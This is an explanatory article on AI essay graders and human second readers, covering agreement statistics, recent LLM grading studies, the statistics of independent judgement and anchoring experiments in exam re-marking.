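# Does a human second reader provide independent oversight of an AI grader?

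## AI graders, second readers and how agreement is measured

An AI grader is software that assigns marks to written work such as exam essays, short answers or coursework. When the marks matter, a person usually judges the work too, often after the software has marked it. Suppose the software gives an essay 5 out of 10, and a teacher then has to confirm or change the mark. She reads the essay and confirms the 5.

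The mark sheet looks the same whether the second reader judged the essay against the marking criteria and reached 5 on her own, or saw the AI's 5, expected a similar mark, and found no strong enough reason to change it. The student has had two opinions in the first case, but something closer to one opinion with a second person's approval in the other.

Regulators rely on sign-off by a human second reader, meaning someone who judges a piece of work after it has a first mark. Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, has stressed that using AI as the sole means of awarding marks breaks current rules (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*). The European Union's AI Act classes software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and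 Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) takes this to rule out marking a national exam by machine without meaningful human control.

### How the software reaches a mark

One kind of AI grader, the scoring engine, learns from human marks. Its builders collect hundreds or thousands of responses to a task, have people mark them, and turn each response into numbers. A statistical procedure finds the weights on those numbers that best reproduce the human marks. The engine applies these weights to new responses to predict the mark a person would have given.

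The method dates from Project Essay Grade, which started at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Its inventor, Ellis Page, first published on it in 1966, and his 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* describes the procedure. At least four teachers judged each of 272 high-school essays, and clerks typed the essays onto punched cards. A program then measured thirty features of each essay, including commas, spelling errors, average word length and the share of very common words. Page acknowledged that none of these was what a teacher cares about. He called the qualities that teachers do care about, such as apt word choice, "trins" (for intrinsic) and their measurable stand-ins "proxes" (for approximation). Together, the thirty proxes correlated at 0.71 with the teachers' judgements.

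Page then fitted the weights on half of a set of essays and applied them to the other 138, which four teachers had also marked. He printed the correlations between all five judges under the heading "Which one is the Computer?" They ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and a reader could not tell from them which judge was the computer.

Page later told Education Week (1995) that the world had not been ready for his program, because students wrote in longhand and nobody had a personal computer. He put it aside and came back to it three decades later, when other engines were also being developed. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the progression from Page's word counts to e-rater and IntelliMetric, which used more linguistic features and machine learning. Since the 2010s many engines have been neural networks, which work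 out their own features from the essays but still learn from human marks.

The other kind of AI grader is a general language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, and it needs no marked essays. Someone gives it the essay and the marking criteria and asks for a mark. Karjus and colleagues did this with Estonian school-leaving essays. In their prompt for the ninth-grade essays, which is typical, they gave the model the student's assignment, a single criterion and a description of what earns 3, 2, 1 or 0 points on it, and asked for the reasoning before the score. They made a separate request for each of nine criteria and added the scores to get a total out of 27.

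The same team built a scoring engine, using features drawn from a pool of 108 linguistic features, for the five criteria that concern language and form. It did about as well as the language models or better, with a clear advantage on punctuation and spelling. Part of that advantage is an artefact, since the engine could predict a 1.5 where the language models had to choose 1 or 2. A language model can, however, give a paragraph of reasons with its mark, which may matter more to a second reader.

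### Four arrangements

Testing programmes combine people and AI graders in several ways, and "a human checks the marks" could describe nearly all of them.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person's mark does |
|---|---|---|
| Human first, machine check | The essay alone | Stands, unless the machine's mark is too far away; then another person reads |
| Machine first, blind second read | The essay, without the machine's mark or comments | Enters an average, or triggers a further reading if the two marks are far apart |
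| Machine first, sighted review | The essay, the machine's mark and often its reasons | Confirms or overwrites the machine's mark |
| Human rescoring on appeal | The essay, and depending on the rules the earlier mark | Replaces the earlier mark if it differs |

The essay section of the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, has used a machine to check a human mark. Texas has an engine mark its state tests first, then sends a share of the responses to people. The teacher with the 5 out of 10 is doing a sighted review. Had she marked blind and given the essay a 7, both marks would have been on file and somebody would have had to resolve the difference, but in a sighted review she may never record the 7.

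In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two human experts mark each essay blind, without seeing each other's marks, and the student gets the mean. If the two marks differ by more than 30%, a third expert reads the essay. Karjus and colleagues report that 8.5% of the 7,672 essays needed a third reading in 2024. Students can also appeal, and 60% of the 96 appeals that year ended in a higher mark. Students who appeal presumably have some reason to, so the 60% can't be read as an error rate for everyone else, but it shows that a fresh human reading often changes the score of record, the mark finally reported.

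### Counting agreement

Nearly all the evidence on AI graders consists of statistics that measure agreement between two sets of marks. Three of these statistics are used most often, and one small example can illustrate them all. Bramley (2007), in *Quantifying marker agreement*, invented 90 responses to a question worth three marks, each with a correct mark and the mark that one marker gave it.

| | Marker gave 0 | Gave 1 | Gave 2 | Gave 3 | Total |
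|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mark 0 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Correct mark 1 | 4 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Correct mark 2 | 1 | 4 | 26 | 2 | 33 |
| Correct mark 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 25 | 31 | 17 | 90 |

*Exact agreement* is the share of responses on which the two marks are identical. Here the marks match on the diagonal, which totals 11 + 18 + 26 + 15 = 70 of the 90 responses, or 78%. This measure is easy to understand but hard to compare across exams, because identical marks are far more likely on a three-mark question than on an essay marked out of 100.

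*Mean absolute difference* (many papers call it "mean absolute error") is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction. Sixteen responses are out by one mark, three by two and one by three, so the total is 16 + 6 + 3 = 25 marks over 90 responses, or about 0.28 of a mark per response.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* corrects for chance and penalizes large misses much more than small ones. The penalty is the square of the miss: 1 for a miss of one mark, 4 for two and 9 for three. The chance result is what we would expect if the marker gave the same numbers of 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s without regard to the responses. Fourteen of the 90 responses deserved 0 and the marker gave seventeen 3s, so by chance about 2.6 responses that deserved 0 would get full marks (14 × 17 ÷ 90). In fact, none did. Doing this for every cell gives the following.

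| Size of miss | Actual responses | Expected by chance | Penalty each | Actual penalty | Chance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 24.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 38.4 | 1 | 16 | 38.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 21.0 | 4 | 12 | 83.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.4 | 9 | 9 | 57.8 |

The actual penalties come to 37 and the chance penalties to about 180. Kappa is 1 − 37/180, or 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. A single response, which deserved 3 and got 0, accounts for almost a quarter of the actual penalties.

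*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) repeats a common convention in automated scoring that a kappa above 0.70 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is strong. Bramley would rather not use kappa. He argues that an exam board wants to know how far its markers fall short of perfection, and that whether they beat chance is irrelevant. Kappa also varies with the spread of the marks, so two exams marked with equal care can have different kappas. Both complaints seem right, but most of the literature reports kappa.

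### What recent studies find

Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies, published up to August 2025, that compared language models with human essay markers. Most reported agreement (kappa or a correlation) between 0.30 and 0.80, but the full range was −0.10 to 0.97. The model with the lowest agreement reached 0.32 once its prompt included example essays. The review gives no average, which is sensible with a range that wide. Its studies rely heavily on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are several generations old.

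Agreement between AI and human graders still varies widely with newer models. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested three models from different companies on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. Exact agreement never exceeded a third. All three models bunched their marks towards the middle, so when the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by about 3.

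Corsi and colleagues widened the spread of marks from one model, Claude, to match that of the human marks. Kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.49, but the average error also rose, from 6.7 points to 7.6. Anyone choosing between the two versions by kappa would have picked the one that was further from the human marks on average.

In other studies, AI graders agree with human graders more closely than human graders agree with each other. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that automated systems outperformed human raters on every agreement measure for French certification essays. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) studied a university computer vision exam, which tests code rather than essays. Two human graders had marked each of the 570 students, and their marks differed by 2.61 out of 35 on average. The best AI grader,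 a Gemini model, differed from the human graders' average by 1.64.

That comparison favors the machine more than it appears to, as Habibullah and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging two graders' marks cancels some of their individual noise, so the machine was compared with a less noisy mark than either human was. If graders' errors are independent and of similar size, a third human of the same quality would land about 2.26 marks from the pair's average, not 2.61. The winning AI grader was also the best of 171 combinations of model and prompt, selected using the same students' work.

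A fairer test in the same paper measures how far the machine's marks are from each grader's marks separately, then subtracts how far the graders' marks are from each other. The Gemini model still did better than a human grader, by about half a mark. GPT-5.5 was level with a human grader, and Claude Opus 5 was worse by more than a mark.

The result also depends on the prompt as much as on the model. A short preamble that asked for harsh marking and forbade partial credit for code that doesn't run made 14 of 17 openly downloadable models much less accurate on this exam, and three of them gave nearly everyone zero. On a second exam, the same preamble made seven of the 17 more accurate, because they had been too generous without it.

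Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, explains the averaging effect with the standard model in testing theory, where a mark is a true score plus an error. The true score is the average a piece of work would get from very many independent markings. In one widely used set of essays, two human markers agreed with a kappa of 0.72. Averaging their marks raises the reliability to 2 × 0.72 ÷ 1.72, or 0.84. A machine that gave every essay its true score would reach √0.84, about 0.92, against that average, and not 1, because the average still contains error. A machine with exactly as much error as one human marker would reach √(0.72 × 0.84), about 0.78, which is still higher than the 0.72 between the two humans.

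The engine Uto tested got 0.80 on these essays, slightly above the single-human level. It averaged 0.75 over all eight essay tasks in the collection, where a machine as good as one human would have averaged about 0.81. So a machine can agree with people better than people agree with each other and still be, at best, an ordinary marker.

### Agreement where nobody knows the right mark

Habibullah and colleagues describe their best graders as "more reliable, not more correct". Their only standard was the two human graders, and for most written work no other standard exists. Bramley reserves the word *accuracy* for cases where the correct mark is known, as in his table of 90 responses. Essay marks can only be checked for agreement, and graders can agree for reasons that have little to do with the essay's quality.

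An AI grader can come close to human marks by knowing what marks usually look like. Yeadon and colleagues had five language models mark sets of short physics essays out of 100, after showing them five sample sets with their human marks. The models' average mark was only 3.16 points from the average of five human markers, who differed from each other by 6.84 points. But the models' ranking of the students' work bore almost no relation to the human ranking (a correlation of 0.03). The models had learned that marks cluster in the mid-60s, and giving every student 66 would probably also have come close to the human average. The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, with an average correlation of 0.05, so there was no dependable ranking for the models to match.

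Two markers can also agree while relying on different information. Page's 1960s program was indistinguishable from four teachers in his table of correlations, but by his own account it made little use of word order. Most of its thirty counts would stay the same if the words of a good essay were shuffled into nonsense. On the French certification essays, the automated systems still tracked linguistic features even where the human raters disagreed, while the humans seemed to use other information as well.

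Agreement among several markers doesn't settle much either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three language models with three examiners on 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The models agreed with each other far more than the examiners did (an average kappa of 0.71, against 0.47). Nearly all of the gap came from three answers on a point that the marking rules didn't cover. The examiners split on those three while the models mostly agreed, but there was no rule to show that the models' shared judgement was right.

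Numerical answers to physics questions can be checked directly. Yeadon and colleagues found 13 cases in which all five models, each from a different company, gave full marks to an answer that the human markers scored at zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer the models accepted was about 4.2 million newtons, which is the force of the water alone. The air pressing down on the water brings the total to about 28 million newtons, nearly seven times as much.

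Uto's calculation assumes that one marker's errors are unrelated to another's. If both err in the same direction on the same work, which statisticians call error correlation, their agreement rises but their marks are no more accurate.

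## What it means for a second reader to be independent

A second reader can be independent of an AI grader in two senses. *Procedural independence* means that she marks without seeing the machine's mark or comments. *Statistical independence* means that her errors are unrelated to the machine's errors, which is an assumption of Uto's calculation. An exam board can ensure procedural independence by hiding the machine's mark and comments from her, but no instruction can guarantee statistical independence, because it depends on what errors the two markers make.

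The statistical sense concerns the readers' errors, because their marks should be related. Two competent markers both respond to the quality of the essay, so a high mark from one makes a high mark from the other more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) make the same point about jurors in *Independent Opinions?*. One competent juror's "guilty" raises the probability that the defendant is guilty, and so the probability that the next juror will agree. They therefore hold the truth fixed and ask whether one opinion still carries information about the other. For marking, we can take only the essays with a true score of 8. The errors are independent in the sense that matters here if the teacher is no more likely to mark one of these essays too low when the machine has given it a 5.

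### Why neither sense guarantees the other

A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it does not make the votes statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls assuming otherwise a "tempting mistake". Voters who never speak to each other may have heard the same misleading witness, and they will then tend to be wrong together.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same anti-missile program and were told not to discuss it with each other. In 1984 the researchers ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were extremely reliable, but at least two failed on 1,255 of the cases. Given each version's failure rate,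 independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Some of the programmers had separately made the same mistake. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers.

Two markers can misjudge the same essay without making the same mistake, because some work is harder to judge. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) works out the arithmetic for breast screening, where a program and a human expert both search X-rays for signs of cancer. The chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance term, which is positive when the same X-rays are hard for both. Suppose, for essays, that the machine and the teacher each badly misjudge 5% of easy essays and 50%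 of hard ones, and that one essay in five is hard for both. Each misjudges 14% of essays overall. If their failures were unrelated, both would misjudge the same essay about 2% of the time. Because they find the same essays hard, both do so 5.2% of the time, even though neither has seen the other's mark.

Conversely, a teacher may see the machine's 5, ignore it, and give the 8 she would have given anyway. She lacks procedural independence, but her errors are no more related to the machine's than if she had never seen its score. Nobody can tell from the record whether the score influenced her, and she may not know herself.

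### A model of the second mark

How much harm the sight of a mark does depends on how far it moves the reader, and a simple model can express this.

- T is the true score of the essay.
- M = T + e is the machine's mark, where e is the machine's error.
- B = T + f is the mark the teacher would give blind, where f is her error.
- R = (1 − w)B + wM is the mark she reports after seeing M.

The weight w runs from 0, where she ignores the machine, to 1, where she copies it. Psychologists who study advice call the same quantity the weight of advice. They measure it by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise. (Anchoring experiments, which come in the next section, show how large w tends to be.)

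The disagreement that anyone else can see is the gap between R and M:

R − M = (1 − w)B + wM − M = (1 − w)(B − M)

So the visible gap is the blind gap multiplied by 1 − w. If an essay has a true score of 8 and the machine gives it 5, a teacher who would have given it 8 blind reports 6.5 when w = 0.5. This reduces the gap from 3 to 1.5. If the school sends an essay to another reader whenever the two marks differ by 2 or more, this essay no longer qualifies. The student loses 1.5 marks, although the two recorded marks appear to agree fairly well.

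A rule set at 2 marks fires only when the blind gap is at least 2 ÷ (1 − w), which is 4 marks when w = 0.5 and 10 marks when w = 0.8. On a ten-mark scale, a 10-mark gap means that the machine gave 0 to an essay the teacher thought deserved full marks, or the reverse.

Lowering the threshold to compensate would require knowing w, but the file contains only R and M. We would see a gap of 1.5 if the teacher's blind mark was 8 and the machine's mark pulled hers halfway towards it, but also if her blind mark was 6.5 and the machine's mark had no effect. Her own judgment of the essay is very different in the two cases, and we would need her blind mark to know which one occurred.

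### Better marks from a weaker check

It would be wrong to conclude that the machine's influence makes the reported mark worse. The error in R is

R − T = (1 − w)f + we

If the teacher's and the machine's errors have the same variance σ², average zero, and have correlation ρ, then

error variance of R = σ² × [1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − ρ)]

With unrelated errors (ρ = 0) and w = 0.5, this comes to half of σ². A teacher who moves her mark halfway toward the machine's is therefore more accurate on average than she would have been alone. Doing so made her mark worse on the essay above, where she was right and the machine was wrong, but on other essays it reduces her own error.

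The table shows how both accuracy and visible disagreement change. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 marks, and gives error variance as a percentage of a single marker's.

| How the reported mark comes about | Error correlation | Error variance | Essays with a visible gap of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's blind mark alone | 0 | 100% | 48% |
| Blind mark, averaged with the machine's afterwards | 0 | 50% | 48% |
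| Sighted review, w = 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| Blind mark, averaged with the machine's afterwards | 0.5 | 75% | 32% |
| Sighted review, w = 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 5% |

A second reader can become more accurate and less useful as a check at the same time. A blind mark averaged afterwards with the machine's produces the same final mark on every essay as a sighted review with w = 0.5, where the teacher does the averaging in her head. But in the sighted review, most of the disagreements go unrecorded. If the teacher's errors are unrelated to the machine's, the rule would catch about 70% of the essays that the machine marks 3 too low when she marks blind, and about 31% when she sees the machine's mark first.

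*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people answered 3,957 questions on matters such as factual accuracy and unsafe or deceptive AI behavior. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time without help, and 64.5% of the time when a Gemini model split the questions into parts and suggested answers to most of them. But on the questions that Gemini by itself got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, a drop that can't be seen from overall accuracy alone. When people instead got a list of candidate answers from a Claude model, overall accuracy fell slightly, and accuracy on the model's mistakes fell by more. The questions had right answers, unlike most essays, and the researchers caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the help.

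The improvement in accuracy isn't guaranteed either, since the halving depends on the machine being about as accurate as the teacher. If its errors are typically twice as large as hers, w = 0.5 makes her error variance 25% higher than if she had worked alone, and 75% higher if the errors also correlate at 0.5. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reaches a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, where a weak AI can make a worker less accurate if she treats its advice as fresh evidence when it overlaps with what she already knows. As the overlap grows, the range in which the pair is more accurate than either alone narrows.

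The teacher may have no way of knowing how accurate the machine is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that whether she can still be sure of benefiting from it depends on how its errors relate to hers. If the two sets of errors are unrelated or run in opposite directions, she need only know that the machine is somewhat informative to find a small weight for its judgement that is sure to help. If the errors run in the same direction, she can be sure of a gain only when the machine is accurate enough, or her own judgement noisy enough, to outweigh the overlap. Human and language-model errors did run in the same direction on the forecasting and social science questions Byun and Wilder examined.

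The model also assumes that people blend two figures, but often they don't. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, pooled more than 100,000 judgements from 49 advice experiments. Compromise was the most common response overall, but people frequently kept their own figure, and in some studies they did so more often than they compromised. They adopted the advice outright less often. A teacher who copies the machine on half the essays, chosen without regard to who is right, and ignores it on the rest has an average w of 0.5, but she gains no accuracy because every reported mark carries one marker's full error. She does preserve half of the large disagreements, more than the sighted reviewer in the table, but an average weight can't distinguish the two.

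### Wiseman's markers, who were not supposed to agree

The classic case for keeping judgements separate comes from the 11-plus, the exam that selected English children for grammar school. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) recounts Wiseman's 1949 proposal that four people mark each composition separately. They worked quickly, from general impression, and wrote nothing on the script. The child's mark was the sum of their four marks.

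Wiseman chose markers whose two markings of the same scripts correlated at 0.7 or higher. He did not require them to agree with each other, and considered low agreement between experienced teachers desirable because each composition was then "illuminated by beams from different angles". A marker who is consistent with herself makes few random slips, so most of her disagreement with a colleague comes from a stable difference of view. Adding four markers' scores together partly cancels these differences.

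Combining marks from several markers only works if the markers have something in common. Cox objected in 1967 that multiple marking was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Four markers who were each consistent but had nothing in common would produce a very stable total that meant very little. Pilliner replied two years later that the objection holds only in that extreme case, and that when markers agree reasonably well, the total expresses a real consensus. Wood and Quinn suggested in 1976 that a correlation of 0.50 to 0.60 between markers was about right. If the markers' errors are unrelated, that correlation gives the combined mark a reliability of 0.67 to 0.75 with two markers and 0.80 to 0.86 with four.

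Wiseman reported reliability as high as 0.946, but Lucas later questioned whether he had measured agreement between markers or only each marker's consistency with themselves. The doubt looks justified, because two teams of four would agree that closely only if individual markers correlated at about 0.81, and markers that similar would have little of the diversity of viewpoint that Wiseman praised.

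More recent studies find smaller benefits. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes an analysis of 512,224 marks from live English exams in six subjects, in which double marking improved reliability only slightly. Ofqual suggests that exams themselves have changed since the 1980s. Halving the error also helps less when the error is already small, as on a short question with a detailed mark scheme. An open-ended essay leaves more room for the improvement Wiseman wanted.

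His method also depends on what we take the right mark to be. Wiseman defined the true mark as the pooled judgement of an infinite number of markers, which is close to the definition of a true score used here. According to Brooks, English exam boards have instead assumed that the more senior the examiner, the truer the mark. On that view, a difference between two markers is the junior one's mistake, whereas under Wiseman's definition it is information about the essay. A weakness of the pooled definition is that if every marker in the pool overrates the same kind of essay, the average mark will be too high as well, and the formulas above will not detect the error.

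### "A second person looked, so errors would have been caught"

Schools and exam boards may use this argument to reassure students, and it needs at least five premises.

1. The second person read the essay and is able to judge essays of this kind.
2. Her judgement did not depend on the machine's mark.
3. Where the machine was wrong, she was not wrong in the same direction.
4. Her disagreement reached the record, and it was large enough for someone to act on.
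5. Whoever acted on it moved the mark towards the right one.

Seeing the mark threatens premise 2 and, if w is above zero, also weakens premise 4. The teacher who read the essay with a true score of 8 was competent and would have been right, but seeing the mark made the disagreement she recorded too small to matter. Correlated errors break premise 3 but not premise 2. For example, a blind reader who also thinks the essay deserves a 5 has no disagreement to record. Premises 1 and 5 concern who the readers are and what powers they have, and can fail even when the two markers are independent in both senses.

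If any of the first three premises is false, the two marks can still be close, so a low rate of disagreement can't show that the arrangement is working unless we already have reason to believe those premises.

*Majority rules*, a review of research on how people combine opinions, finds that they consistently fail to account for correlation between their sources. In some of the experiments, they did so even when researchers had told them that the forecasters' errors were correlated at about 0.8. The mistake can be large, because several sources with correlated errors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones (Clemen and Winkler, 1985, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*). Two equally accurate markers are worth about 1.3 independent markers if their errors correlate at 0.5, and about 1.1 if they correlate at 0.8.

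### Three awkward readers

A teacher who marks without seeing the engine's mark is procedurally independent, and would satisfy an inspector who checked only for that, even if she learned the standard from the same sample answers the engine was trained on. But if those samples included no good essays that took an unusual approach, both she and the engine may undervalue such an essay. Hiding the engine's mark doesn't help that student, because the teacher already gives it no weight (w = 0). Whether the low mark is an error depends on the pool of markers that defines the true score. It is an error if the pool includes teachers who learned from other samples, but if everyone learned from these samples, marking such essays lower has become part of the standard.

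A different teacher writes down a mark, then sees the machine's, and may revise. Here it makes more sense to judge the independence of each mark than that of the reader. Her first mark of 8 is as good as a blind second read, and its gap of 3 from the machine's mark stays on file even if she revises. Her revised mark of 6.5 is not independent, because she had seen the machine's mark by then. Strigini and colleagues considered this order of work for X-ray readers and thought it protected their judgement better than showing them the program's output at the start. But they doubted that readers would keep to it, since looking at everything at once is quicker and readers might do so without noticing. Unless the teacher's first mark is locked once she records it, the procedure becomes an ordinary sighted review.

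The third teacher changes one machine mark in five, chosen at random, and tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 2 marks. A rule that flags differences of at least 2 marks would flag 20% of her essays, compared with 16% for the honest but anchored reviewer in the table. A manager who judged reviewers by how often they override the machine would prefer her. But she changes accurate and inaccurate marks alike, which raises the error variance by a fifth, given the error sizes assumed in the table. If she ignored the machine and wrote down random numbers, she would be independent of it in both senses but useless as a reviewer. Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, the usual mathematical basis for trusting many judges over one, requires each judge to be right more often than wrong as well as independent.

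## Anchoring: how seeing the first mark changes the second

Experiments in which one examiner re-marks another's scripts suggest that second readers often give a weight of a half or more to a mark they have already seen. If so, the choice between sighted review and a blind second read matters.

In psychology, *anchoring* is the influence of a number someone has already seen on their later numerical judgements. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes it as a shortcut in which people who have to predict a number usually start from a relevant value, if one is available, and adjust it. This usually works well, but it leads to predictable errors.

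The best-known demonstration of anchoring used a starting value that had no bearing on the answer. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who got a 10, and 45 among people who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

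### Why a visible mark pulls

The original explanation is that people adjust too little, because they move away from the starting value only until they reach an answer that seems acceptable. This can easily happen in essay marking, where several marks for the same essay are usually defensible. Suppose a teacher would accept anything from 6 to 9 for an essay. She may move up and stop at 6 if the machine gave it 5, or move down and stop at 9 if the machine gave it 10. She could defend either mark in good conscience, even though they are three marks apart.

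A later explanation is that the first mark directs the second reader's attention. A teacher who sees a 5 starts by asking whether the essay is a 5, so she looks for the weaknesses a 5 would have, and most essays have some. If she had seen an 8, she would have looked for different things. The first marker's ticks and comments also draw her eye to what the marker noticed and away from what the marker missed.

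A reader may also move towards the first mark because she sensibly treats it as evidence. Another examiner's mark carries information about the essay, whereas the number on the wheel had no connection to the United Nations, so any movement towards that number was a mistake. In the model from the previous section, if the two markers' errors are unrelated, the best weight on the first mark is 0.5 when they are equally accurate and 0.2 when the first marker's errors are typically twice as large. Billington (2009), in *Exploring second phase samples*, notes that some researchers consider it entirely legitimate for examiners to take a colleague's marks into account in order to agree on a standard.

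A reader who used the first mark as evidence would give it less weight if it came from a poor marker, whereas an anchored reader would drift towards it regardless. An experimenter could separate these two effects by planting false marks on scripts, but the exam experiments below all used marks that examiners had really given, so they measure the combined effect. The combined effect matters for independence because a reader who moves halfway to the first mark hides half of her disagreement, even if she has good reasons for moving.

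### How far examiners move

In 1979 Roger Murphy had two senior examiners re-mark photocopies of the same 200 scripts from O-levels, the exams that English pupils then took at 16. Half of the scripts still carried the original examiners' marks and comments, while Murphy had removed them from the other half, according to the abstract published by AQA, an English exam board. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) reports that when the original marks were visible, the new marks differed from them by 2.74 marks on average and correlated with them at 0.94. On the clean scripts, the average difference was twice as large, at 5.51 marks, but the correlation was only a little lower, at 0.87.

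Carmen Vidal Rodeiro's 2007 experiment used 200 GCSE exam scripts in each of two subjects. For each subject, two senior or experienced examiners each re-marked 100 scripts with the original marks visible and the other 100 without them, so every script got one re-mark of each kind, from different examiners. If a new mark differed from the original by more than 10% of the maximum, the principal examiner settled the case.

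| | Classical Greek, blind | Classical Greek, sighted | English, blind | English, sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mark | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Average difference from original mark | 1.97 | 0.67 | 5.64 | 1.84 |
| Exact agreement | 17% | 50% | 3% | 36% |
| Correlation with original mark | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Scripts sent to the principal examiner | 2.5% | 0% | 51.5% | 11.5% |

In the last row, a rule that depends on recorded disagreement sent 103 of the 200 English scripts to the principal examiner after blind re-marking, but only 23 after sighted re-marking. Judging by their speed, the sighted readers don't seem to have been skimming. Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour either way, although some had expected the annotated ones to be quicker. A school that checked its second readers' work by timing them would therefore have found nothing wrong.

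In the weight model, the visible gap is the blind gap multiplied by 1 − w, so dividing the measured visible gap by the measured blind gap estimates 1 − w. For Murphy's examiners, this is 2.74 ÷ 5.51, so w is about 0.50. For Vidal Rodeiro's examiners, w is about 0.66 in Greek and 0.67 in English.

These estimates are rough. Examiners in the sighted condition saw comments as well as marks, so the estimates don't separate the effect of the marks from that of the comments. The problem may be greatest for essays, since *Examiners annotations practice and purpose* reports that examiners comment more often where questions require longer answers. Murphy's two conditions also used different scripts, and if the clean scripts were harder to mark, the ratio exaggerates the effect. Fearnley (2005) reports in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE* that Murphy considered this the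 only possible doubt about his conclusion, and Vidal Rodeiro's design removes that doubt.

An average weight also doesn't show whether examiners sometimes copied the first mark outright. If every senior examiner in English had blended the two marks with w = 0.67 and rounded the result, only blind re-marks within one mark of the original would have become exact matches. About 15% of the blind re-marks were that close, but 36% of the sighted re-marks matched the original exactly, so the examiners seem to have kept the first mark on many scripts. For Greek, the same calculation gives 45% exact agreement and the actual figure was 50%, so blending explains most of the result there.

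### A second mark that adds less

Fearnley tested whether averaging two marks still improves accuracy when the second marker can see the first mark. One group of examiners marked clean copies of 100 scripts in GCSE English and AS-level business studies. Another group marked the same scripts in pairs, with the second examiner seeing the first one's marks and comments. Fearnley compared all their marks with those of a senior examiner who had marked clean copies.

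When Fearnley matched examiners on their past record, averaging two blind marks brought the result closer to the senior examiner's by 0.6 of a mark in both subjects, out of 54 in English and 55 in business studies. When the second examiner could see the first mark, the gain was 0.4 of a mark in English and nothing in business studies. These gains are small, and Fearnley doubted that even blind double marking was worth its cost.

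The weight model explains why a sighted second mark would add less than a blind one. The sighted mark already contains part of the first mark, so averaging the two counts the first marker's opinion twice. With w = 0.5, the average is three-quarters the first marker's opinion and one-quarter the second's. If the two markers are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the average has 62.5% of a single marker's error variance, compared with 50% for two averaged blind marks or for the sighted mark alone. In this case, a school that averages a teacher's sighted mark with the machine's gets a less accurate result than if it used the teacher's mark alone.

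But this may not be the main reason for the result in business studies. Fearnley's blind and sighted groups were different people, and the sighted group marked more generously, giving an average of 28.2 marks, against 25.6 in the blind group and 22.8 from the senior examiner. Averaging two marks can't remove leniency that both markers share, so pairs from the sighted group might have gained little even if they had marked blind.

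Seniority doesn't seem to protect examiners from anchoring. Fearnley had another senior examiner mark the English scripts with two assistants' marks visible. These assistants were severe, averaging 32.4 and 32.5 when the examiners in both groups averaged more than 36. The senior who saw their marks averaged 33.6, while the one who marked clean copies averaged 35.1. The first senior's marks also correlated more closely with the two assistants' marks (0.92 and 0.96) than with the other senior's (0.86). This evidence comes from only one person in one subject, and he may have been severe anyway.

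Anchoring also affects how accurate exam boards believe their markers are. English boards have had a senior colleague re-mark a sample of each examiner's work partway through the marking period, with the original marks visible. For 12 examiners of A-level physical education, Billington compared this check with two samples of clean scripts that the principal examiner had marked in advance. All 12 looked most accurate in the check where their marks were visible. Their marks differed from the senior marker's by an average of 3.1% of the largest possible difference, compared with 7.0% and 8.2% on the clean samples.

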